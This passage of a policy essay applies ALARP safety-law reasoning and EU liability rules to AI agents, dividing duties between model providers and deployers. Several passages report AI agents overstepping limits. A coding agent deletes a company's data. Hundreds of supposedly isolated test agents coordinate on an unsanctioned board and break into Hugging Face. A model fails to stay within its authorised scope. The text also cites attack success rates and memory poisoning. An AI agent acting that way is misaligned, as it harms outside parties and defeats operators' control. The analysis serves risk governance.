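Regulators' guidance ranks next, but the ICO's study of agents is not guidance. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* describes a note by CNIL, the French data protection regulator, on measures that might reduce the risks agents pose to personal data.

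Singapore went further on 22 January 2026, when its government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for companies that deploy agents. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. In Britain, a foreign agency's advice would probably rank no higher than the "other written sources" that regulators may recognise.

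IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers all three kinds of control. It recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs, and enforcing this in software rather than through prompts. It calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It suggests guardrail models for risks that fixed rules cannot easily define, such as harmful content.

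This fits HSE's preference for engineering over procedure, but the framework is weaker on HSE's other conditions. IMDA asks companies to weigh an agent's risks against its benefits without saying when a control costs too much. Its advice is also too general to settle many cases. For example, it lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, and elsewhere describes agents that need approval only above a set amount. The retailer would have to choose the amount itself. A checkpoint on payments would also miss most of the harm to the retailer's customers, which comes from wrong refusals.

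IMDA's advice to give customers a human contact would help with those. It would justify the line on each refusal about how to reach a clerk.

Technical standards are less advanced. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme in February 2026 to develop standards for agents, covering identity, security and how agents work together. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST's early steps are listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors, and a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents. These steps gather views and do not yet give companies a standard to meet.

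OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, has a guide to threats against agents. IMDA refers readers to it for fuller coverage of threats such as memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory. A company can use the guide to check for overlooked attacks, but a list of threats does not show how much protection is enough.

The EU's AI Act gives more force to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The presumption does not help the retailer, because its refund agent is not a high-risk system.

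Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers the company's management system and does not show that a particular agent's risk is ALARP. IMDA also describes outside testing of single agents. A consultancy, Knovel, tested whether a property company's agent leaked information between departments. Knovel logged in through accounts with restricted access and asked indirect questions, such as asking about a hotel's revenue from a property user's account. A certificate based on such tests would need renewing whenever the agent's model or tools changed.

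### Where the sources agree

When independent bodies recommend the same control, that is better evidence of good practice than any one document.

| Control | IMDA | Other sources | Case for good practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions, enforced by software | Least access by default | The ICO on unnecessary data; Meta's rule of two; ONR's preference for engineering | Strong |
| Human approval of selected actions | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Anthropic on high-stakes changes; the AI Act requires a means to intervene, for high-risk systems | Moderate, because sources differ on which actions |
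| Guardrail models | Where fixed rules cannot define the risk | Mostly the companies that make them | Weak |

The sources are not fully independent. IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, and several of the firms in its case studies sell AI products. But there is also test evidence for narrow permissions. Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details the application did not need. Withholding those details from the agent would have prevented this, even if the agent judged them relevant.

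A company should now treat narrow permissions as the minimum and be ready to justify not using them. It still has to make its own case for how much human review it uses and for any guardrail model.

Established good practice may not be enough. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, it is sufficient for major industrial sites only if the risk to society is broadly acceptable and no group or individual bears a relatively high risk that is not ALARP. Under that rule, the retailer would have to consider the risk to its frequent returners separately.

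### What companies do

IMDA's case studies show some careful practice. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
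| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, live deployments | Nothing |

This resembles HSE's three bands, although Dayos ranks requests by judgement and sets no frequencies. Dayos's treatment of password resets is questionable, because staff can reset a password again but cannot undo what a thief did with the account in the meantime.

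Terminal 3, a data privacy company, restricts its payroll agent more tightly. Before each monthly run, a human resources director specifies which records the agent may use and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details.

Other firms in the same document do less. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain software, runs 26 internal agents and designed the system to have as much information as possible. This design conflicts with IMDA's own advice on least access.

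Companies that contribute case studies to a government framework are probably more careful than most. Fixed keys and skipped approvals are common elsewhere, as the data on tool servers and Claude Code showed. HSE warns that a universal practice may fall short of good practice, so a company cannot defend a fixed key by showing that its competitors use one too.

### What reopens the judgement

Good practice changes as technology develops, as people learn more about a hazard, and as they become less willing to tolerate it. When a code or standard becomes stricter, HSE expects the owner of an existing plant to check whether the plant can meet the new version, and to upgrade it if that is reasonably practicable.

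Good practice for agents can change within months. IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026, four months after the first, and updated it again on 5 June. The new version added advice on managing changes and on measuring how often reviewers override an agent. A company that had adopted the January version would have needed to look again at both.

IMDA recommends defining in advance which events trigger a review. The table adapts IMDA's list of events to the refund agent and adds two more, higher volume and cheaper safeguards.

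| Trigger | What may change | What to redo first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Error rates, and the share of errors the guardrail catches | Tests of the agent with and without its safeguards |
| New tool or wider access | The worst the agent could do | The bands |
| Higher volume | Total harm, and the risk to frequent users | The risk to the most exposed customer |
| An incident | Estimates of frequency or harm | The estimate that the incident contradicts |
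| Cheaper safeguard | The sacrifice | The cost test for controls the company refused |
| New guidance or law | The minimum standard | The comparison with good practice |

Higher volume matters most when the same people use the agent more. If the retailer's customers all made twice as many requests, the frequent returner's yearly chance of a wrong refusal would rise from 1 in 31 to about 1 in 16. If the growth came from new customers, each person's risk would stay the same.

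A safeguard that was too expensive to be required can become compulsory if its price falls. The retailer checks 2,000 refusals before they go out and declined to check the other 18,000. HSE takes the current situation as the starting point, so the retailer now has to consider only those 18,000, where checks would prevent £7,000 of harm. At a disproportion factor of 3, the retailer must check them if the price of a check falls from £4 to about £1.17.

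IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full review when the agent gets a new model or more autonomy. But rephrasing instructions without changing their meaning can noticeably affect how often some models succeed, so the retailer should at least rerun its tests after editing a prompt.

New AI models arrive far more often than new industrial plant. The chemical plant in HSE's example had 25 years left to run. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data in April 2026 ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and tests published the same year already covered a later model, Claude Opus 5. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026.

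Three years is the right period for judging the retailer's permissions, even if it replaces the model sooner, because the hazard is the agent's access to customer accounts, and that access continues when the model changes. The permissions also work with any model, whereas test results apply only to the version tested. Over three years, the permissions more than pay for themselves. If the retailer charged the whole £18,000 set-up cost to a model that lasted four months, the net cost would be £14,000 and the harm prevented £9,000, a ratio of about 1.6, and the permissions would wrongly appear to have too little time to repay their cost.

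Some new deployments don't need a fresh case. ONR allows a company that builds several reactors of the same design to use the previous one as a template, if the overall nuclear risk is low, the timescale is reasonable and the company makes a suitable case. The company must still take account of operating experience and differences between sites. By analogy, the retailer could reuse most of its case if a second shop used the same agent, with the same model and tools, and served the same kind of customer. A new model version in the original shop is a bigger change, because the model makes the decisions.

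### Can a company drop human review when the model improves?

Suppose the retailer switches to a model that makes half as many wrong refusals, and wants to stop the checks that cost £8,000 a year. The other figures stay the same.

| | Wrong refusals a year | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Old model with review | 325 | £13,000 |
| New model without review | 250 | £10,000 |
| New model with review | About 163 | £6,500 |

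Under ALARP, the retailer must judge review by the harm it would still prevent, even though customers would be better off than last year without it. With the new model, review would prevent £3,500 of harm and cost 2.3 times that amount. This is below the disproportion factor of 3, so the retailer must keep review.

The retailer may drop the checks once the new model cuts wrong refusals by more than about 62%, because the ratio then passes 3. At a factor of 10, the cut would have to be about 89%. The retailer could also check only the refusals most likely to be wrong. It therefore has two ways to reduce its checking, which matters because it might object that it is being punished for buying a better model, much as the nuclear taskforce complained of a ratchet.

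HSE tells its inspectors that "Relaxation of control measures will be exceptional". Its examples are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. A large, well-measured fall in an agent's errors is a comparable change, because it also reduces the danger. If the model is the same and the retailer just wants to save £8,000, the argument is reverse ALARP, and it fails because the checks cost only 1.14 times the harm they prevent.

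IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent, and warns that a low rate may mean they are approving without looking. It may also mean that the agent has improved, so a low rate cannot justify ending review on its own. Planted errors would help to tell the two explanations apart, because attentive reviewers would still catch them.

The retailer can also measure the new model directly. About 12.5% of the refusals that clerks now check are wrong. To drop the checks at a factor of 3, the retailer must show that fewer than 4.8% of the new model's refusals of this kind would be wrong. It could be 95% confident of that if it found no more than seven wrong in a random sample of 300. The sample would need slower, more careful checks than usual, because clerks doing routine checks miss 30% of the errors.

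A lower error rate counts for less where a single mistake could do great harm. In such cases, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. If review keeps an agent out of the intolerable band, the company needs an equivalent control in place before it removes the reviewers.

Two of IMDA's cases show the difference. GovTech reduced the number of approvals its developers had to give by letting them run coding agents in sandboxes. This replaces a procedure with an engineered control, and a sound sandbox limits the damage even if the model errs. GovTech had first planned to use separate containers but switched to the coding tools' own sandboxes, partly to make adoption easier. Convenience alone would not justify that switch. The tools' sandboxes would have to protect as well as the containers, or the containers' extra cost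 would have to be grossly disproportionate to the extra protection.

Stability Solutions has staff vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent, to filter out attacks and attempts to extract secrets. The company expects to stop needing this check as the agent improves. Dropping it would require stronger evidence than a fall in ordinary mistakes, because attackers can choose messages that exploit the agent's remaining weaknesses. The tests of agents' privileges also showed that more capable models can be easier to attack.

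Removing review can also be hard to reverse. IMDA warns that staff may lose the skills to do a process by hand once agents take it over. The retailer could reduce this risk by checking 300 refusals each year after they have gone out. Even at £10 for each thorough check, this would cost £3,000 instead of £8,000. It would keep some clerks in practice and show whether the error rate had risen enough to justify bringing back the full checks.

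## Which duties fall on the deployer and which on the model provider?

The retailer can change its agent's permissions, its clerks' work and the number of requests the agent handles, but only the model provider, the company that trains and supplies the model, can change the model itself. Safety law divides responsibility according to who controls what. HSE starts from the principle that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. Its ALARP guidance limits each duty holder's assessment to risks that the duty holder can control, or whose consequences it can mitigate, in running its own business.

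The word "mitigate" extends the duty to risks that the deployer cannot prevent. The retailer cannot stop its provider from releasing a faulty update, but it can cap refunds, so its assessment should include that risk. ONR similarly expects duty holders to assess risks within their "control or influence", including outside risks they can act to reduce.

### Who controls what

The deletion of PocketOS's data involved four companies, and each controlled something different.

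| Company | What it controls | What it could do about such a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model provider | Training, classifiers that run with the model, who gets access to which model, publication of test results | Train the model to stop and ask before it deletes data |
| Cursor, the agent's builder | The agent's tools, built-in instructions and default approvals | Ask a person before any destructive command |
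| Railway, the cloud provider | What each credential allows, and whether customers can undo an action | Delay deletions, as it now does |
| PocketOS, the deployer | Credentials, data, human review, volume of work | Keep live credentials away from the agent |

Any one of these measures might have saved the data, and under HSE's approach none of the companies could excuse itself by blaming the others. In R v Associated Octel (1996), a contractor's employee was burned while repairing a tank at a chemical plant. The House of Lords upheld the plant owner's conviction because the repair was part of the owner's own business. By the same reasoning, the gas supplier could not defend itself by saying that another company's model had misfiled a leak report. It would have to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable itself.

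Control can also shift between the provider and the deployer. When a provider replaces a model without notice, the deployer's test results no longer describe the agent it is running. Many providers let customers stay on a dated version for a time, so the deployer can choose when to switch and test the new version first.

### Supplier duties in British safety law

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work" to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe when a person at work uses it. They must also test it, tell customers what use they designed or tested it for, and revise that information if a serious risk comes to light. Whoever installs the article must ensure that the installation doesn't make it unsafe. Connecting a model to a company's systems resembles installing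 an article.

These duties cover only what is within each supplier's control, and suppliers may rely on other people's tests where that is reasonable. A customer can also take over part of the duty in writing. For example, a vendor could sell the warehouse its rota agent on condition that the warehouse agrees in writing to check every rota for fatigue. That agreement would relieve the vendor of some of its duty to make the agent safe, but not of its duty to inform.

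Importers have less room to limit their responsibility, because they must answer for what a foreign designer or manufacturer did even if it was outside their control or a customer has given an undertaking. A British firm that imported an American-built agent could therefore be responsible for the American firm's design. It is less clear whether a company "imports" a model that it only reaches over the internet.

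It is also uncertain whether section 6 covers software. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government told a peer in June 2018 that the section applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software, and that suppliers must devise tests sufficient to show their product is safe. But a minister's answer doesn't bind a court, and the Act's *General interpretation of Part I* defines an article for use at work as "plant" designed for people to use or operate at work, or a component of such plant. Software that controls a forklift fits that definition better than an agent that writes rotas on a remote server.

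The government has shown little sign of applying its own reading. When a parliamentarian later asked what testing the Department for Work and Pensions' AI software had undergone to meet section 6, the reply on Parallel Parliament named no tests.

### What the EU's AI Act assigns

The AI Act gives separate duties to those who provide general-purpose models, those who provide AI systems and those who deploy them.

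Article 53 of the EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires the provider to document the model for regulators and to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Their providers must test the models, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the authorities.

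Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant to the system's purpose. They must also tell the provider about risks they discover and stop using the system if it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

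Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. If the warehouse company used a general office agent to allocate shifts according to workers' behaviour, it would take on the provider's duties, including the Act's test of residual risk. The original provider would then have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

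Most duties under Articles 25 and 26 will start in December 2027, under the postponed timetable for high-risk systems. The two articles don't cover the refund agent, whose deployer can expect only the information that Article 53 requires model providers to give companies building on their models.

### Who pays when an agent is defective?

The AI Act regulates conduct before harm occurs, while the new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), determines who compensates people afterwards. The directive treats software as a product and does not require the injured person to prove fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

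Suppose a gas supplier in Germany builds a leak-sorting agent on another company's model, and a misfiled report leads to an injury. The supplier counts as the agent's manufacturer even though it built the agent for its own use. The model would probably count as a component, and its provider would also be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The provider could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the supplier's design of the agent, such as an instruction to treat short messages as billing questions. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a share from the other.

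ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company buying a finished agent and selling it under its own brand is also a manufacturer. So is one that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control before putting it into service. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the Directive requires courts to consider any failure to do so when deciding whether the product is defective. A vendor that advertises its guardrail as protection against harm therefore takes on more risk than one that sells it as a filter with a known miss rate.

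Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A company could therefore pass the ALARP test by adopting every reasonably practicable control and still be liable. It can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may limit that defence.

The Directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally, and damage to property unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes. A wrong refusal or a leaked salary would not qualify by itself. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that only natural persons can claim, so a company would have to rely on other laws if an agent damaged its systems.

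Some EU countries did not have national laws for the new Product Liability Directive ready by the 9 December deadline. About two months earlier, only Hungary and Croatia had finished putting it into national law, 12 other countries had started and 13 had reported no significant progress, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October, but Ireland had still published no draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December. A directive applies to private companies only through national law, so a person injured in a country that misses the deadline may at first have to rely on the old rules.

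Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules, but the rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that the Act's strict liability typically applies only where AI is part of a tangible product. The Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes extending strict liability to software and AI systems. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to report in late 2027.

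### What contracts can shift

Contracts can move costs between a provider and a deployer, but they have less effect on the people an agent harms. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

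The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. But the Taskforce agrees that an AI system cannot be liable under English law, so a company that used the same argument in England would probably lose too.

Contracts between businesses commonly cap the provider's liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. If the retailer pays £6,000 a year for its model and a faulty update costs it £60,000 in wrong refusals in a week, the retailer can recover at most £6,000 under such a cap. The provider has less reason to test its updates because it bears at most a tenth of the loss.

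OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, insurance and employment without human review. The deployer therefore has to pay for the reviewers, and the provider doesn't have to show that review works better than a change to the model. Similarly, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA.

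The Directive forbids any contract term that limits a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. But a company that builds a small firm's software into its product may agree not to reclaim compensation from that firm. Matheson advises companies to settle who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to fix it. The contract should also guarantee access to the information needed to investigate a safety problem.

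### When each side counts only its own costs

Under HSE's rule, only the duty holder's own sacrifice counts, and ONR applies this rule to neighbouring nuclear sites. When one site argues that a measure costs too much, it may not include what the other site would spend. Two sites may make a combined case only if they belong to the same legal entity. A model provider and a deployer are almost always separate companies, so each would do its own ALARP calculation.

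This can leave out a measure that is worth its total cost. Checking all 18,000 refusals that the retailer sends out unchecked would cost 10.3 times the harm it prevented, and checking the riskiest 6,000 would cost 4.9 times. With a disproportion factor of 3, the retailer may decline both. If the provider added a confidence score to each refusal for £2,000 a year, clerks would need to check only 3,000 refusals. Those checks would cost £12,000 and prevent £4,900 of harm.

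The score prevents no harm by itself, so a provider that considers only its own actions can refuse to supply it, leaving the retailer with no score to use. Together, however, they would spend £14,000 to prevent £4,900 of harm, a ratio of 2.9, which passes the test.

ONR's word "influence" could solve this problem if it means that the provider must count the harm its score would allow the retailer to prevent. The provider would then have to supply the score, and the retailer would have to use it, because the £12,000 cost is only 2.4 times the harm prevented. But both companies would have counted the same £4,900 of harm, which can lead them to spend too much.

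| Provider's cost for the score | Provider's ratio | Retailer's ratio | Joint ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| £10,000 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 |

In the second row, each company's own test requires it to act, although a single company that owned both businesses could refuse. To avoid both errors, a regulator would have to let the two companies submit a joint case, which ONR's rule prevents.

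The number of deployers also affects which party should act. Suppose a model sometimes attaches the wrong file to an email, causing £1,000 of harm a year at each of 1,000 deployers, or £1 million in total. The provider could fix the fault with further training for £500,000 a year. Each deployer could instead build its own check for £4,000 a year.

| Who acts, and for whom | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Ratio |
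|---|---|---|---|
| One deployer, for its own customers | £4,000 | £1,000 | 4 |
| All deployers, each for its own customers | £4 million | £1 million | 4 |
| The provider, at one deployer's request | £500,000 | £1,000 | 500 |
| The provider, for all deployers' customers | £500,000 | £1 million | 0.5 |

With a factor of 3, every deployer may refuse, and the provider may refuse each request if it judges them one at a time. The £1 million of harm then continues, although £500,000 would prevent it. HSE's advice to assess risk across the whole system supports the last row, which a duty on deployers alone would never cover.

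Some measures are much easier for the deployer to take than for the provider. The retailer can limit its agent's replies to the address on file, but the provider doesn't know which address that is. The provider's only option would be to stop the model from sending email altogether, which would take a useful function away from every customer.

### What a deployer needs to know

A deployer needs the provider's failure rates as well as its own data to do these sums. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If each test costs £1.10 to run and check, 1,000 deployers would spend £3.3 million repeating tests that the provider could run once and publish. Section 6 supports this division by allowing a supplier to rely on existing tests. The deployer would still have to test its own permissions, data and mix of requests, because the provider can't reproduce them.

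Providers publish test results in system cards, long reports that accompany new models. Most of these results concern dangerous capabilities, misuse, the model's behaviour in tests of its aims, and attacks. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reports that in a test with hidden instructions, attackers succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 5% rate would have risen to 40% with ten attempts and over 99% with a hundred. A deployer that knew only the single-attempt rate would therefore badly misjudge how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

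System cards rarely give the figures the retailer needs most, such as how often the model refuses a valid claim or changes the wrong customer's record. They may also describe a model with different safeguards from the ones a deployer will use. A useful disclosure would show failures by type, the number of tests, the agent's permissions, whether the classifiers were on, and what changed since the previous version.

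For ordinary agents, the AI Act does not require model providers to give error rates to the companies building on their models. The minimum information they must give covers matters such as the model's intended tasks and technical requirements. Providers of models with systemic risk must document their evaluation results, but for regulators rather than for these companies. Buyers of high-risk systems will get more information, because the instructions must state the accuracy that the system's provider measured.

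Courts can force disclosure after harm occurs. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can obtain evidence from the defendant. German law also lets a court order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that aren't being sued, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A model provider ordered to disclose evidence this way can still protect its trade secrets, and the court doesn't presume a defect if the provider discloses nothing. Such disclosure may help an injured customer, but it comes too late for a deployer deciding whether to launch.

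### When the provider runs the agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible.

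OpenAI was the provider, builder and deployer. It controlled the model, the network the agents could reach, the monitoring and the number of agents. It needed no failure rates from other companies and bore all the costs itself, so it could have made a combined ALARP case. The break-in was a failure of permissions and monitoring, and uncertainty about who should act does not explain it. Hugging Face still had to secure its own systems, because HSE expects duty holders to address outside risks whose consequences they can mitigate.

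AISI and the model developers divided control differently in AISI's hacking tests. As the deployer, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so it bore much of the responsibility for containing the agents. The developers were responsible for training their models not to attack outsiders even without filters.

Liability law also has a gap for harm during testing. Under the new Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A provider could argue that this exemption covers an unreleased model. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects recent agent incidents to a wider argument over who should be responsible for harm before commercial deployment.

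In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised. Only the provider could have acted on these results, because deployers hadn't yet tested the model on their own work. The decision protected every deployer, including those that would have given the model broad permissions.

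It was probably too strict for some deployers. A retailer whose software enforced every limit might have used the model safely, whatever the model attempted. The provider can't easily tell careful deployers from careless ones, but it could release a model first to customers whose controls it had checked.

Under HSE's test, a provider deciding whether to withhold a model counts its own lost revenue as a cost, but not its customers' lost savings. Leaving out those savings makes it easier to require the provider to withhold the model. But the lost revenue also gives the provider a commercial reason to release it, and no law obliged OpenAI to weigh that revenue against the harm to deployers' customers with a bias towards safety.

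### How should the duty be divided?

The UK government favours placing duties on the deployer. In Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025), a minister said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". The deployer knows what its agent does and whom it could hurt, and it sets the permissions. In many industries it already answers to a regulator, and an injured customer knows to complain to it. But this approach fails in the case of the wrong attachments, where 1,000 deployers may each reasonably refuse a repair that the provider could make for much less.

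In UK Parliament's *NHS: Artificial Intelligence*, the government acknowledged that AI complicates the division of responsibility between manufacturers, software licensors and users in healthcare. It has asked NHS Resolution to examine how existing liability rules apply.

Strict liability would give providers a reason to make such repairs. A provider that paid for the harm at every deployer would spend £500,000 to avoid £1 million in claims. The Law Commission's proposals would move British law in this direction. However, providers can't control deployers' permissions, and a provider that had to pay for deployers' careless use might withdraw useful features from everyone. The Commission's approach would also do little for the retailer's customers unless it covered purely financial losses.

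Joint liability, which the EU's Directive adopts, means the injured person does not have to work out whether the model or the agent's design was at fault. The companies can then divide the cost according to their contract. But a retailer that has agreed to cap the model provider's liability at £6,000 will bear most of the loss, even if the model caused it.

Some European politicians want new rules to cover what the Directive leaves out. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault-based claims, but it later withdrew the proposal. Members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over reviving such rules, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* explains that Italy has acted alone, and that since 30 September 2026 people harmed by an AI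 system there can ask for evidence, benefit from a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly. Such rules help victims who can't see how an agent reached its decision, but they don't settle which company should have prevented the harm.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For agents, that party depends on the measure. The provider can repair the attachment fault most cheaply, and the retailer can restrict recipients most cheaply. Calabresi's rule fits HSE's control principle well because it assigns duties by measure instead of making one company responsible for everything. But it requires someone to compare the costs, and neither company has to show the other its figures.

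A duty on providers to publish failure rates would therefore help under any of these schemes, and it would take little extra work where they have already run the tests. If a provider objects that the figures would help attackers, it could publish the success rates of attacks and withhold the methods, which are more useful to attackers. Rates from a provider's own tests could also mislead deployers whose work is different, which is a reason to publish the test conditions along with the results.
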